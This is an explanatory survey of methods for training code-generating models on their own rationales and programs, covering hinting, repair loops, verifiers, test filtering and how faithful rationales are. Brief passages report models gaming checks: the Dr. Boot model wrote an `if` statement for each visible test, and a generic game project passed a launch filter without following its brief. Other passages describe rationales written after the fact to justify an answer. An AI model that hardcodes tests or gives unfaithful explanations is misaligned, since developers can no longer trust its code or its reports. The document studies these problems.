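| None | 30% | 13,054 | 183 |
| A solution without its rationale | 78% | 12,036 | 160 |
| A solution with its rationale | 98% | 1,873 | 9 |

They then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without hints and the other with full solutions as hints. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the model scored 54.8% before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and 20.2% after training on the hinted ones. All the responses in both sets had correct answers, so checking answers could not have prevented the drop.

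Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to the loss of expressions of uncertainty, which help a model notice and abandon a bad approach. But the hinted responses were also about six times shorter, and this comparison can't separate the two possible causes. Scores also fell, though less sharply, when they penalized the ten uncertainty words during GRPO. That supports their explanation, but the penalty also shortened the responses.

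*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) also found, on mathematics, that training a student model to imitate a model that can see the solution reduces exploration without improving accuracy. Some projects instead train the student to differ from that model, according to *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026). When *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* tested a simple version of this, the student briefly improved, then became long-winded without reasoning better.

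The damage may be smaller for code. SDPO shortened responses and raised scores on LiveCodeBench, but Kim and colleagues point out that training and testing on the same 131 problems rewards a confident style. In their own experiments, models trained with SDPO on small sets of mathematics problems learned quickly but did worse on new problems than they had before the training. A developer who adds hinted rationales should therefore test on unfamiliar problems. The table also suggests an easier precaution, giving the weakest hint that works.

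### Falling back on the reference program

*Dr. Boot*, Noah van der Vleuten's 2023 master's thesis, uses the reference program as a training target instead of a hint. It trains the 770-million-parameter model CodeT5 on programs without rationales. In each round, the model writes one program per problem. If the program fails, the model gets it back with feedback and tries to repair it. A successful repair becomes a training target, with the failed program and the feedback in the prompt. If the repair also fails, the reference program is used as the target instead.

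Every problem therefore contributes to training in every round. On MBPP, training with repair reached a greedy pass@1 of 18.4%, compared with 15.9% for the same loop without repair and 15.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on reference programs. These scores are for first attempts, so learning to repair also seems to have helped the model write programs from scratch. Telling the model only that its code was wrong worked about as well as showing it the interpreter's output.

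Repair training lowered pass@10 on APPS to 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for the loop without repair. Most APPS problems were too long for the 512 tokens that CodeT5 could handle in training, so this result is weak evidence against the method. Repair at test time was also rarely worth the extra compute. On MBPP, one attempt plus one repair solved 18.1% of problems, while two independent samples solved 19.7%.

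The thesis also shows how feedback can go wrong. When the prompt contained all three MBPP tests, the model learned to write an `if` statement for each test, so van der Vleuten showed it only one. In APPS, the reference programs passed the example tests extracted from the prompts on only 61% of training problems, so feedback from those tests would have led the model to try to repair correct programs.

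Every run included the reference programs, so the experiments don't show how much the fallback contributed. The fallback also fits poorly with training on rationales, since reference programs come without them. For the hardest problems, the developer would have to train on code alone or have a model write a rationale for the existing program.

### Splicing hints into a failed attempt

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) keep the useful part of a failed attempt and add a hint only where the reasoning stalls. Their method, SPLICE, uses three models. A demonstrator (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) writes the rationales, a stronger tutor (Gemini 2.5 Pro) has a reference solution, and a student (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) trains on the results. All the problems are math problems from olympiads and the AIME.

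1. The tutor divides the reference solution into steps.
2. The demonstrator writes a rationale and a solution.
3. The tutor checks the solution several times and accepts it only if every check agrees.
4. If it rejects the solution, it finds the last paragraph of the rationale that made progress. The program running the loop deletes everything after that.
5. The tutor writes a hint in the demonstrator's style, and the demonstrator continues from there.

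Hints have five levels, from naming the next goal (level 0) to carrying out the step where the demonstrator is stuck (level 4). The level rises after a stall and falls after progress. Early versions of the demonstrator's output often didn't follow the hints, so SPLICE blocks the token that ends the reasoning, along with words such as "wait" and "but", for 200 tokens after each hint.

The loop produced accepted solutions for 2,130 of 2,500 problems, 768 of them without a hint. The table shows how the student did after training on different datasets. The proof scores are out of 7 and cover 1,440 attempts at 45 problems.

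| Training data | Rationales | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE rationales | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Without corrupted rationales | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without over-hinted rationales | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

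With corrupted rationales removed, SPLICE beat the unaided successes by 4.6 points on the AIME. Its lead in mean proof score was 0.11, with a 95% interval from -0.01 to 0.23, which could be due to chance. The SPLICE dataset was also more than twice as large. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because the 2,500 unaided attempts did worse, but many of those were wrong. The demonstrator had only one unaided try at each problem, and more tries would probably have added successes. Comparing SPLICE with an equal number of unaided successes would show more clearly what the hints contribute.

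The over-hinted rationales were 219 examples in which the demonstrator received the strongest hints and still made no progress. Removing them barely changed the scores, but the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proofs without intervention, up from 820. Training on rationales that made no progress seems to have taught the student to keep writing without finishing the proof.

Parts of this method should carry over to code. Unit tests could replace the tutor's check of the final solution, using less compute and not relying on a model's judgment. The hint levels also translate easily. For `second_largest`, a level 0 hint might be a reminder to handle repeated values, and a level 4 hint might supply `set(nums)`. Finding the last useful paragraph is harder because tests can't run on a half-finished rationale, so the method would still need a capable tutor.

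### Training a verifier on the failures

The failed programs can also train a second model to recognize failure. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a generator on passing solutions, as in STaR, and trains a verifier on both passing and failing ones. At test time, the generator writes many candidates and the verifier picks one.

The verifier learns from pairs consisting of a right solution $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ to the same problem. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

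$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{V(y^+ \mid x)}{G(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{V(y^- \mid x)}{G(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the verifier, $G$ is a fixed model fine-tuned on the original data, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely $V$ stays to $G$. Training raises the probability of correct solutions relative to incorrect ones, and the verifier ranks candidates by $V(y \mid x)$. Reference solutions count as correct, so a problem can supply pairs even if every sample failed.

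The measure of success is best-of-k, the chance that the top-ranked of k candidates is right. Suppose the verifier ranks the four attempts at `second_largest` in the order A, B, D, C. The correct attempts are A, which ranks first in three of the six possible pairs, and D, which ranks first in one, so best-of-2 is 4/6, or 67%. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 83%. Even a perfect verifier can only raise accuracy from pass@1 to pass@k.

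Hosseini and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each round. On MBPP and HumanEval, V-STaR scored 4 to 12 points higher than earlier self-training and verification methods. The gains leveled off at about 16 candidates. Also using the verifier to choose training examples did not substantially improve results.

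These models are now far out of date, and part of the gain came from using 64 candidates per problem at test time. Some later systems check or revise candidates instead of only scoring them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that looks for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, five rounds of refinement at test time raised the larger model's score from 304 to 502. A learned verifier is most useful when a new problem has no tests to run.

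### Choosing between the options

| Option | Reference solution | Stronger model | Extra inference | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program as a hint | Required | No | Another attempt per failed problem | A copied program with a rationale written in hindsight |
| Failing test as a hint | No | No | Another attempt per failed program | A fix for that one test, or a "repair" of a correct program |
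| Partial plan as a hint | Often | Often | Writing and checking plans | A student that relies on plans it won't have later |
| Reference program as the target | Required | No | None, or one repair attempt | Code without the reasoning behind it |
| Spliced hints | Required | Yes, as tutor | Repeated tutor calls during data collection | Rationales that wander or repeat themselves |
| Verifier | Helpful | No | Many candidates for every new problem | A high score for a wrong program that looks right |

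No single kind of hint works best everywhere. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the same kind of hint could help on one benchmark and hurt on another. The model has few or no successful attempts to draw hints from on hard problems, and a fixed reference solution may not match the approach the student has started.

Showing the model the tests it failed is a sensible first choice because it needs no other model and reveals little of the answer. If the model still fails, giving it a partial plan is safer than giving it a full program. If a stronger model can solve the problem and show its rationale, most of this is unnecessary because the student model can train on that rationale directly. SPLICE didn't do this because Gemini's full rationales weren't available.

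## Whether filtering by tests beats training on everything

Filtering by tests discards failed attempts, which take about as much compute to generate as successful ones and can make up most of the data on hard problems. The alternative is to fine-tune on every sample, and published results conflict on which works better. In one large comparison, the model trained on passing programs scored lowest. In 2026, researchers at Apple improved six models without checking any programs. In other experiments that year, unfiltered samples added nothing or did harm.

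### Failing samples that beat passing ones

Ahmad and colleagues tested the filter on the part of their OpenCodeReasoning dataset that comes from CodeContests, whose problems have tests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the rationales and programs. The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored after fine-tuning on three versions of the data.

| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
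| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Ahmad and colleagues decided that varied problems mattered more than correct solutions and did not use tests to filter their final dataset of 736,712 Python samples.

However, the full dataset is about three times as large as the one filtered by tests, and scores were still rising when the researchers expanded their data to 736,712 samples. Training on a random third of the full dataset would have shown how much of the 7.1-point drop came from having less data, but the researchers don't report such a run.

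The passing and failing datasets are the same size but cover different problems. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing samples came from harder problems, so the 5.3-point gap could be due to the choice of problems rather than the mistakes in the code. Some of the failing programs were probably also correct, given how often the tests in CodeContests reject correct submissions.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either passing or failing solutions to the same roughly 41,000 problems. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher on average across their coding benchmarks. The "passing" solutions passed only 85% of tests on average, compared with 5% for the failing ones, so the experiment compared mostly correct programs with almost entirely wrong ones. It also left out the hardest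 problems, which rarely have a passing solution.

### Simple self-distillation

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned models on programs the models had written, without checking the programs first, so the procedure needs problems but no tests.

1. Take about 10,000 competition problems and sample one solution to each from the model. Most of the models use a higher temperature than usual.
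2. At each step of sampling, rule out unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, this means keeping the 20 most probable tokens, then the smallest group of those that holds 80% of their probability. This is called truncation.
3. Remove empty replies and single-line stubs, and keep everything else.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining samples.
5. Choose a new temperature and truncation setting for using the trained model.

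All six models improved on LiveCodeBench. The table shows percentage scores before and after training on two sets of its problems, v6 and v5.

| Model | v6 pass@1 | v6 pass@5 | v5 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
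| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

The v6 set has only 131 problems, and Zhang and colleagues also used it to explore temperature settings. The v5 set is a useful check because it has 374 problems. The gains on v5 are large for two of the Qwen models and small for some of the others.

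Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing forks, where several next tokens could lead to a good solution, from locks, where only one token is right. The first line of `second_largest` is a fork, for example, because it could start a sort or a loop. There is a lock after `sorted(set(nums))[`, where the correct continuation is `-2` but the model still gives some probability to other indices. A high temperature increases both exploration at forks and mistakes at locks, and a low temperature reduces both.

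Training on truncated samples reduces this conflict. Truncation leaves only one or two tokens at a lock but several at a fork, and the model learns both patterns. In a small simulation, training raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, which raised the chance of getting three locks right in a row from 42% to 85%. Because the trained model made fewer errors at locks, it could use a higher temperature and explore more at the forks.

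Changing the temperature without training did not have the same effect. Across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% on v6. Its best score was 11.8 points below the trained model's.

They also trained this model on deliberately bad data, sampled at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the replies contained no usable code, and many turned into a mix of languages partway through. The model still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, as long as truncation was on when it answered the test problems, so correct programs can't account for much of the gain.

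These results show that a model can improve without a filter, but Zhang and colleagues never trained on only the passing samples, so a filter might have added to the gain. The method also had side effects on smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a shell-scripting version of HumanEval fell from 47.5% to 31.7%.

### When unfiltered self-training hurts

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered self-training on Qwen3-4B. For the filter, the model judges its own solutions in three stages, without running tests. It predicts the question from the answer and compares its prediction with the real question, looks for factual and logical errors, and then checks whether the answer is complete and correct. The strictest version repeats every stage five times and accepts a solution only if every judgment is positive.

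| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.1% | 37.5% | 59.3% | 50.8% |
| Unfiltered samples | 43.0% | 36.4% | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered, 8 samples per question | 49.0% | 41.9% | 69.3% | 60.4% |

Training on unfiltered samples made the model slightly worse at code and better at mathematics and science. Training on filtered samples gave the best results on all four benchmarks.

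Part of that advantage could come from drawing eight samples per question, which gives more questions an acceptable solution. On code, though, one sample per question was enough, leading to scores of 49.3% and 41.4% with three repeats of each judgment. A weaker filter, with four samples per question and no repeats, led to 44.8% and 35.2%, below the untrained model. Because the results are uneven across settings, differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

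Differences in training might explain why unfiltered code helped in Apple's experiments but hurt in Lee and Liang's. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8 with light truncation, so their training data was closer to the model's usual output. They also trained for up to 4,000 steps with 64 examples per step, while Zhang and colleagues trained their thinking models for 300 steps with 32 examples per step, or about one pass through the data. Long training on samples from which the model can learn little could cause overfitting, but neither team tested this.

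### Measuring the value of a precise filter

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence for filtering. It varied the filter's precision (the share of accepted samples that are correct) while keeping the number of training samples fixed.

In the first task, the model reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete video game project for Godot, an open-source game engine. The filter, called STRICT-LAUNCH, runs the project briefly without a display. It accepts the project if the engine exits normally and reports no errors in reading the code, loading scripts or finding files.

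Passing this check shows much less than passing a unit test, because the check doesn't cover what happens in the game. Zhou and colleagues wrote one generic project with a few moving objects and submitted it for 25 different briefs. It launched cleanly every time, but a model judge found that it followed none of the briefs.

The experiment started with Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on 111 example projects. In each round, the model made eight attempts per training brief, and the researchers kept up to two that launched cleanly. They then fine-tuned the original model on the examples plus the new projects. On 25 tasks from genres outside the training data, the share of attempts that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after the first round, 30.9% after the second and 42.2% after the third.

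To test the filter itself, they repeated the first round with a looser check that only opened the project and closed it again. This check accepted 887 of 888 attempts, so it was almost the same as having no filter. With the same number of new projects as before, the model reached 8.6%, no better than where it started.

The gains were largest on what the filter measured. Out of 100 attempts, the number that launched and, according to the judge, followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4. The number of clean launches rose faster, so the share of launching games that followed their brief fell from roughly 57% to 34%.

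Zhou and colleagues then used unit tests on introductory APPS problems. Their starting model, a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They trained it on three sets of its own samples, each containing 1,300.

| Samples | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
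| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

The sets covered different problems, but the first still beat the second by 3.3 points on the 173 training problems common to all three.

In another experiment, they mixed passing and failing samples in fixed proportions, with the same number of samples for each problem. Pass@1 rose by 7.4 points when every sample passed, 3.6 points when half did, and 1.9 points when a quarter did. The gain $\Delta$ was almost exactly proportional to the share of passing samples $\pi$:

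$$\Delta(\pi) \approx \pi\,\Delta(1)$$

A third experiment comes closest to the choice developers face, which is whether to keep or discard failing samples. A model trained on 708 passing samples scored 0.9 points lower than one trained on 944, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding 236 failing samples to the 708 made the model worse, widening the gap to 2.2 points.

False fails mattered far less than false passes. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct samples and drew a training set of the same size from the rest, pass@1 changed by only 0.03 points. A filter can therefore reject many correct programs without much harm if enough remain for each problem. With GRPO, however, which penalizes samples that fail, false fails reduced the model's training performance about as much as false passes did.

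### Own samples and a teacher's samples

Whether the samples come from the model itself or from a teacher probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a model samples at temperature 1 without truncation, and a developer fine-tunes it on everything it writes. The average gradient at the start of training is

$$\sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \sum_z \nabla p_\theta(z \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

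where $z$ is a rationale and program. The model already assigns these samples the right probabilities, so on average they give it no reason to change. A filter breaks this balance by removing some of the samples, and Apple's method breaks it by changing the temperature and truncation.

The same argument doesn't apply to samples from a teacher model. DeepSeek-R1 writes rationales that a 14-billion-parameter student would rarely produce, and training on them moves the student toward R1 even when the final program is wrong. A failed attempt at a hard problem may contain a useful analysis and fail because of a single coding error. Filtering should therefore matter more for a model's own samples than for a teacher's, as it did in the experiments with games and APPS.

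A model can also learn the format of a task from its own wrong answers. Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, had the base model CodeQwen1.5-7B write coding tasks, solutions and tests, then trained it on 15,600 examples chosen in different ways. The base model scored 45.7% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Training on failing solutions raised this to 57.9%, randomly chosen solutions to 61.6%, and passing ones to 65.2%. Failing solutions alone therefore produced more than half of the gain, probably because the base model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

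Filtering itself added 3.6 points, or about six of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. Increasing the random dataset to 27,700 examples didn't close this gap. However, the random solutions came from all the tasks, including those with no passing solution, so Wei and colleagues matched the number of examples but not the problems.

### New content or sharper output

Training can teach a model something new, or it can sharpen its output, so that it more often writes good solutions it already writes occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares a model that gained new knowledge from a DeepSeek teacher with one that learned only the teacher's style of reasoning. The model with new knowledge improved on questions of every difficulty, including those the base model almost never solved in 256 attempts. The model that learned only the style improved on easier questions but often got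 worse on the hardest.

Self-training on games looks like sharpening. On four of Zhou and colleagues' 25 test tasks, the starting model never produced a clean launch in 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeded on all four. But the starting model succeeded between 3 and 23 times when given 512 attempts at each of the four, so training had made success far more frequent on tasks the model could already do occasionally.

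Apple's method also seems to sharpen the model's output, but at the level of individual tokens and regardless of whether the program works. Its gains at pass@5 don't rule this out, because five attempts miss many solutions that the model can already write. A test filter and token-level sharpening could therefore complement each other.

### Problem difficulty and faulty tests

A filter also changes which problems the model trains on, and this can matter more than whether the solutions are correct. Gureja and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size, one with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones, and the other with those shares reversed. Models trained on the harder dataset scored about 6 points higher, which was twice the advantage the study found for passing solutions over failing ones. In OpenCodeReasoning, the benefit of the harder problems in the failing set could easily have outweighed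 the harm from errors in its programs.

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with samples from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1. Wrong samples hurt the student on easy problems but not on hard ones. Because most of their problems were hard, they kept every response, for a total of 1.5 million mathematics and coding examples.

The mixing experiments on APPS can't show whether filtering by tests beats training on everything, because each failing sample replaced a passing one on a problem the model had already solved. In OpenCodeReasoning, many of the failing samples came from problems with few or no passing ones, so filtering them out may leave no examples for some problems.

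Strict filters work less well when the tests are faulty. Gureja and colleagues used model-written tests and found that accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of them generally worked better than requiring 100%. When human programmers wrote new tests for a sample of the rejected programs, 49% of those programs passed. But Zhou and colleagues used existing APPS tests and found that requiring programs to pass all of them worked better than requiring half, by about one point.

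### Filtering over several rounds

Most of these comparisons cover a single round of training, which may understate the value of a filter. On APPS, a second filtered round added 2.6 points, and the number of training problems with a passing sample rose from 527 to 660. A precise filter therefore provides more varied data as the model improves. Without one, mistakes from one round can become training data for the next. Nobody in these studies ran the unfiltered version for several rounds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

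### A comparison to run

A developer can measure the effect of the filter by training with and without it on the same problems, using the same number of samples from each. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems several times each. At least one sample passes on 600 of them, and 40% of the samples on those 600 pass. Four training runs can use this pool of samples.

| Run | Problems | Examples | Expected passes |
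|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered: one passing sample per solved problem | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Matched: one random sample per solved problem | 600 | 600 | 240 |
| Everything: one random sample per problem | 1,000 | 1,000 | 240 |
| Mixed: one passing sample per solved problem, one failing sample for each of the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

The gap between the filtered and matched runs is the effect of the filter. Comparing the mixed run with the filtered one shows whether failed attempts at unsolved problems are useful, the main question OpenCodeReasoning leaves open. The run on everything shows the result of skipping the tests.

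1. Fine-tune from the same starting weights, with the same number of training steps in every run.
2. Choose the best sampling temperature for each trained model on a validation set. Do the same for the untrained model, since a better temperature alone might explain part of the gain.
3. Measure pass@1 and pass@k on held-out problems, split by difficulty. The filter may affect them differently. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trains models to write more varied solutions, reports that filtering raised pass@1 on three benchmarks but had little effect on the share of problems solved within several attempts.
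4. Repeat each run with several random seeds. Zhou and colleagues used between 8 and 23 for their experiments on APPS.
5. If the plan is to train for several rounds, continue the filtered and matched runs for at least one more.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the difference between the two runs. If the filtered run gains 5 points, the proportional rule from APPS predicts a gain of about 2 points for the matched run, a difference of 3. Suppose the difference between the two models' pass rates varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is then about 2.6 points with 131 test problems and 1.4 with 470, so a test on 131 problems could easily miss the effect.

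The same rule suggests that a filter helps little when most samples already pass. If a strong teacher's samples pass 90% of the time, removing the failures would add only about half a point to a 5-point gain, and losing the hardest problems could reduce the gain by more than that. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) also found that a student's gains from more accurate rationales eventually leveled off, though it tested reasoning tasks outside programming.

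## What passing code does not show about the reasoning

The test filter lets some poor rationales into the training data, as it did with attempt D at `second_largest`. The model is trained to write the whole rationale, so it learns the mistakes too. This matters when developers read rationales to decide whether to trust a program.

Take the buggy version of `second_largest` from the section on NExT. It collects every number `<=` the largest when it should collect only those `<` the largest. Suppose a model writes this rationale:

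> The loop stops before it reaches the last number, so `rest` is missing a value. Changing `<=` to `<` makes the loop run to the end.

It then makes that change, and the program passes all three tests. The edit is correct, but the explanation is wrong because the loop always reached the last number. The actual fault was that `rest` contained the largest number. The filter keeps both the explanation and the code, and fine-tuning then trains the model to write that a comparison inside a loop controls how long the loop runs.

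### Four properties of a rationale

A rationale can be good or bad in at least four ways that unit tests don't check.

| Property | Question | How a rationale can lack it when the program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Are its statements correct? | It misreads the loop, as above |
| Agreement | Does the program do what it proposes? | It proposes sorting the list as it stands, but the program removes duplicates first |
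| Faithfulness | Does it reflect how the model reached its answer? | The model remembers a published solution and writes a derivation to go with it |
| Helpfulness | Does it help a reader? | It says only that the comparison is wrong and needs fixing |

A rationale can have some of these properties without the others. The program does exactly what the rationale above proposes, even though that rationale is false. NExT's prompt told the model to pretend it had reasoned through the execution on its own, so a NExT rationale can be true in every detail and still misrepresent where its variable values came from.

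Faithfulness is the hardest property to check because it can't be established from the text alone. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could pick an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. In one of their examples, a model asked where a woman could store her sunglasses reasons that people keep sunglasses in purses and answers "purse". They find it encouraging that the rationale doesn't mention gender, but acknowledge that a model can choose an answer in a biased way and give unbiased reasons for it. A better test would be to change "woman" to "man" and see whether the answer changes. For code, a developer could rename `second_largest` to `f` without changing the description. If the model then fails, it was probably relying more on the familiar name than on the analysis in its rationale.

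Some of the training text may be neither rationale nor program. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* describes a task to remove duplicates from a list while keeping the order of first appearance. One passing reply gave a correct program, then continued into unrelated code about Android permissions and reached 6,945 tokens. Another passing reply was 114 tokens long. The tests ran only the extracted program, but fine-tuning would have used the full reply.

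### How often passing programs have faulty rationales

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 programs, each with a rationale, from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues. Of the programs, 210 passed their tests. The table shows how many had sound rationales.

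| Rationale | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 185 | 56 | 77% |
| Faulty | 25 | 757 | 3% |

The rationale was faulty for 11.9% of the passing programs. Zhang and colleagues write that 18.5% of sound rationales led to wrong code, but their counts give 56 of 241, or 23.2%.

Taken at face value, the counts show that the tests are very effective at filtering out faulty rationales. Of all rationales, 24% were sound, compared with 88% of those whose programs passed. Filtering once by test results would multiply the ratio of sound to faulty rationales by 24, compared with 4.5 in the earlier calculation.

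The labeling method makes these figures less certain. Four experienced developers sorted 262 of the failed samples by cause, and four students labeled the remaining 551, with two per sample. They worked from the task description, a reference solution and the test results, including error messages. The paper describes this procedure for the failed samples but gives very little detail about how the 210 rationales with passing programs were judged.

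Knowing the test results may have influenced how the annotators labeled the rationales. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, all 70 passing programs were labeled as having sound rationales and all 160 failing programs as having faulty ones. This match would be surprising if the annotators had judged the rationales independently of the test results. If they tended to assume that a passing program had a sound rationale, the true share of faulty ones is higher than 11.9%.

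The rate, 11.9% overall, also varies a lot by model. Gemini had faulty rationales for 18 of its 59 passing CoderEval programs (31%), o1 for 7 of 66, and R1 for none. None of the 15 passing programs on the SWE-bench tasks had a faulty rationale. The rate in a developer's own data may therefore not be close to 12%.

Some of the "faulty" rationales among the failed samples were reasonable guesses. One task was to write a function that removes a trailing path separator from each string in a list, but the description didn't specify what to do when there were two. A rationale for removing both counts as faulty if the tests require the program to remove only one. Zhang and colleagues trace 53.6% of the problems they found to unclear or incomplete task descriptions.

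A test filter discards sound rationales whose programs fail, and most of these came from the larger tasks. On CoderEval, 12 of 182 sound rationales led to a failing program, compared with 44 of 59 on the SWE-bench tasks. A feature in a large project may require changes to several files, which leaves many chances to make a mistake after planning correctly.

In a second human study, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025), 21 people rated 600 rationales that six models wrote for BigCodeBench tasks. They rated the rationales for efficiency, logical consistency and completeness. Incompleteness was the most common problem, at 44.5%, and missing edge cases alone accounted for 32.2%.

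The completeness of the rationale was only weakly related to whether the program failed, with a rank correlation of -0.22 on hard tasks and -0.10 on ordinary ones. A program can handle an edge case that its rationale leaves out, and weak tests can miss the case. Xue and colleagues asked the models to present their reasoning in short numbered steps, about six per task, so these results may not apply to the much longer rationales that reasoning models write by default.

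### Whether training improves the rationales

Rationale quality can improve even if nobody checks it, because sound rationales lead to passing programs more often. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that NExT's filter doesn't measure rationale quality directly, so they measured it separately, using smaller models and human raters.

The measurement with smaller models is called proxy evaluation.

1. The model under evaluation writes a rationale for a repair task.
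2. A smaller model receives the task and the rationale, and writes one program by greedy decoding.
3. The program runs on the unit tests, and the rationale scores 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise.

Proxy pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k rationales leads a smaller model to a passing program. Ni and colleagues averaged the scores from two smaller models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-S*. They reasoned that a smaller model depends more on the rationale and is more easily misled by errors in it.

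Human raters compared rationales from three models side by side on 104 MBPP-R tasks. They rated how well each rationale explained the bug and how well it suggested a fix. A fully correct answer scored 1, a partly correct but helpful one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The raters also chose the best of the three rationales unless there was a clear tie.

| Model | Own pass@1 | Proxy pass@1 | Human score | Chosen as best |
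|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, untrained | 23.2% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 6.7% |
| PaLM 2-L, after NExT | 49.3% | 28.8% | 50.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9% | 26.6% | 51.9% | 34.6% |

Both measurements show better rationales after training, but a score around 50% still leaves room for many errors. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the trained PaLM 2-L, yet the raters judged 35 of GPT-3.5's 104 bug explanations and 44 of its suggested fixes to be wrong.

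The proxy score rose by only 6.3 points, much less than the model's own fix rate did. Part of this gap may come from the smaller models' limited ability to write code. PaLM 2-L probably also got better at writing fixes in ways that its rationales don't convey, which would add to the gap.

The results on HumanEvalFix-Plus support the second explanation. When Ni and colleagues trained without execution traces, the fix rate rose by about 8 points, but the proxy score barely changed, from 30.4% to 30.6%. The same model's rationales did improve on MBPP-R, the benchmark it trained on. When they trained with traces, the proxy score on HumanEvalFix-Plus rose from 31.9% to 38.0%. A rising pass rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the rationales are improving.

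Proxy evaluation requires few resources and no human readers, but it measures only whether a rationale helps a particular small model write passing code. The false explanation of the loop would score 1, because the smaller model only needs the instruction to change `<=` to `<`. A rationale that contains the finished program would also score 1 if the smaller model copied it. The smaller model would solve some tasks without a rationale, and identifying them would require a separate run with no rationales.

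The score can also be too low, because a short, correct rationale might be enough for an experienced programmer but leave out details that a small model needs. Proxy evaluation also ignores the original program, so it can't detect when the rationale proposes one method and the program uses another. It relies on unit tests too, so it has the same false passes and false fails as the filter.

Ni and colleagues consider the proxy score a reasonable substitute for human ratings because the two broadly agree. Both put the untrained PaLM 2-L well behind the other two models, although they rank those two differently. Three models are too few to validate the method, especially for comparing models of similar quality.

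The human ratings have a different limitation, because Ni and colleagues rated rationales for development set tasks whether or not the model had repaired the program. The trained model repaired more programs, so its rationales could have improved on average even if those that came with passing code were no better.

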